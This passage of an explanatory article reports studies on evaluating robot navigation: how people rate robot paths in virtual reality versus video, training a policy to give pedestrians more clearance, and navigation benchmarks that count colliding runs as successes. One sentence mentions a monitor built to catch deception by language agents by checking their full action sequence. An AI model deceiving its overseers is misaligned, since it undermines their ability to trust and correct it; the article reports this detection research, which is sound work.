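| Satisfaction before seeing the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
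| Satisfaction afterward (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of decisions regretted | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally before they saw the outcome, so a comparison at that point would have missed most of the difference. Simulating whether a screen has the right resolution is easy, but a simulation for a robot has to include the danger in question. Even then, one simulated run of the fast path would show no crash 99.9% of the time.

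Evaluators can also use records they wouldn't ordinarily see. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a monitor that checks a language agent's full sequence of actions, not just its final answer.

### The same path on a screen and in virtual reality

People may judge the same robot path differently depending on how they see it. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025) asked 31 people to compare pairs of simulated paths in virtual reality, on video from a person's viewpoint and on video from above. Each person judged the same 25 pairs in all three formats, for a total of 2,325 choices.

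Choices matched between any two formats 67% to 69% of the time. The study doesn't show how much of the disagreement came from the format, because nobody judged a pair twice in the same format and people might have changed some of their choices anyway. When choices differed, people tended to prefer shorter, straighter paths on flat video, and these sometimes passed closer to the person. The researchers did not test whether this pattern was statistically significant. Participants felt more confident about their judgments in virtual reality.

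The researchers then fitted a reward model to the choices from each format and trained a policy on a mixture of 20% learned reward and 80% handwritten reward, which included a penalty for collisions. They ran each policy 1,000 times in simulation.

| Source of the preferences | Collision rate | Average closest distance to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual reality | 5.8% | 1.33 m |
| Video from above | 5.8% | 1.20 m |
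| Video from a person's viewpoint | 4.9% | 1.28 m |
| None (handwritten reward only) | 5.2% | 1.25 m |

The differences in collision rate are small enough to be due to chance. The preferences probably taught the robot little about collisions. They contained no direct evidence about them, because the researchers had removed every path with a collision before anyone judged the pairs. The preferences could still affect how much room the robot gave people.

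### More room for people, but no fewer near-collisions

A policy can become more considerate toward people without becoming safer overall. In *Act on What You See*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained OmniVLA, one of the policies that CHOP adapted, in two stages, neither of which used human preference labels.

For the first stage, software took camera images of pedestrians from SCAND and replaced each person with an object, such as a trash can, in the same place. The policy learned to leave at least 15 centimeters more room for the person than for the object:

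loss = max(0, 0.15 − (clearance from the person − clearance from the object))

Other terms kept the policy close to the recorded paths, made it respond consistently to people of different appearance, and discouraged unnecessary caution around objects.

In the second stage, software checked the LiDAR measurements from the next second or so of each recording. If the smallest clearance was below 15 centimeters, the policy learned to stop. If it was between 15 and 30 centimeters, the policy learned to slow down and follow the clearest of 25 candidate paths. Otherwise, it learned to imitate the recorded path. An extra penalty protected what it had learned in the first stage.

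The researchers tested the policies on 4,902 images from other recordings. They counted a near-collision whenever a predicted path came within 60 centimeters of an obstacle. They also used matched pairs of images to test whether the policy distinguished people from objects.

| Training | Near-collisions | Average clearance | Accuracy on person–object pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 2,460 | 0.79 m | 52.8% |
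| First stage only | 2,580 | 0.68 m | 96.0% |
| Second stage only | 1,043 | 1.12 m | 36.0% |
| Both stages | 334 | 1.38 m | 93.0% |

After the first stage, the policy was much better at telling people from objects, but near-collisions rose slightly. The loss helps explain the rise because, like the Bradley-Terry loss, it depends only on a difference, so it sets no minimum clearance. It is already zero for a policy that passes people at 30 centimeters and objects at 15, even though both distances count as near-collisions.

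Most of the safety improvement came from adding direct information about future distances. The test favors this stage somewhat, because the training paths were chosen for LiDAR clearance, which the test also measures. The robot also didn't drive the predicted paths. In a smaller experiment on a real robot, the fully trained policy passed through a narrow corridor in all 18 trials without a collision. The original policy succeeded in 2 of 13 trials and collided in 4. With a pedestrian, the trained policy reached the goal in all five trials and the original in one.

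### Collisions in runs that count as successes

Navigation tests can miss collisions too. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) examined six published systems that follow written directions through simulated buildings. A run counts as a success if the robot stops within three meters of its goal, even if it hits something on the way. The simulator normally lets the robot slide along an obstacle it hits and continue.

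On 1,839 routes, the share of successful runs that included a collision ranged from 38.5% to 56.8%, depending on the system. The system that reached the goal most often also had the highest share. When the researchers turned sliding off, so that an obstacle stopped the robot, success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points. If developers built preference pairs from such runs by labeling the successful one as the winner, many winners would include collisions.

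The researchers then added a separate collision check, which needed no training and did not use the policy's scores. Before each forward step, it used depth images to estimate how close the robot would come to an obstacle, and blocked the step if the distance was below five centimeters. It also recorded where the robot had previously become stuck. After blocking a step, it turned the robot toward a clear direction and returned control to the policy.

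The policies' scores predicted collisions poorly. When a policy chose a risky action, a safe alternative with a similar score was available at most 4% of the time. Choosing among the policy's highest-scoring actions would therefore have prevented few collisions, while the separate check could turn the robot in a direction the policy had not scored highly.

The table shows the results with sliding on, as percentages of all runs.

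| System | Successes without the check | Successes with it | Contact-free successes without the check | Contact-free successes with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETP-R1 | 64.6% | 63.8% | 37.7% | 50.1% |
| ETPNav | 56.9% | 56.3% | 34.0% | 45.4% |
| StreamVLN | 56.0% | 56.7% | 34.4% | 42.5% |
| CMA | 30.2% | 29.6% | 17.8% | 21.9% |

The check made successful runs cleaner without measurably reducing success. With sliding off, it also raised success by 6.9 to 29.3 points on the five systems tested, mostly by freeing robots that would otherwise have stayed stuck.

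Contact still occurred in 21% of ETP-R1's successes, down from 42%. After repeated interventions, the check lets some risky steps through to avoid trapping the robot. It needs depth images from all around the robot, and the researchers have not tested it on a real one. The simulation had no moving people and measured only whether contact occurred, not how forceful it was or whether it would hurt anyone.

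Better sensing could remove much of the remaining contact. With sliding off, ETP-R1 succeeded without contact in 39.2% of runs when the check used depth images and its memory of blocked positions, and in 61.3% when the check used the simulator's exact map.
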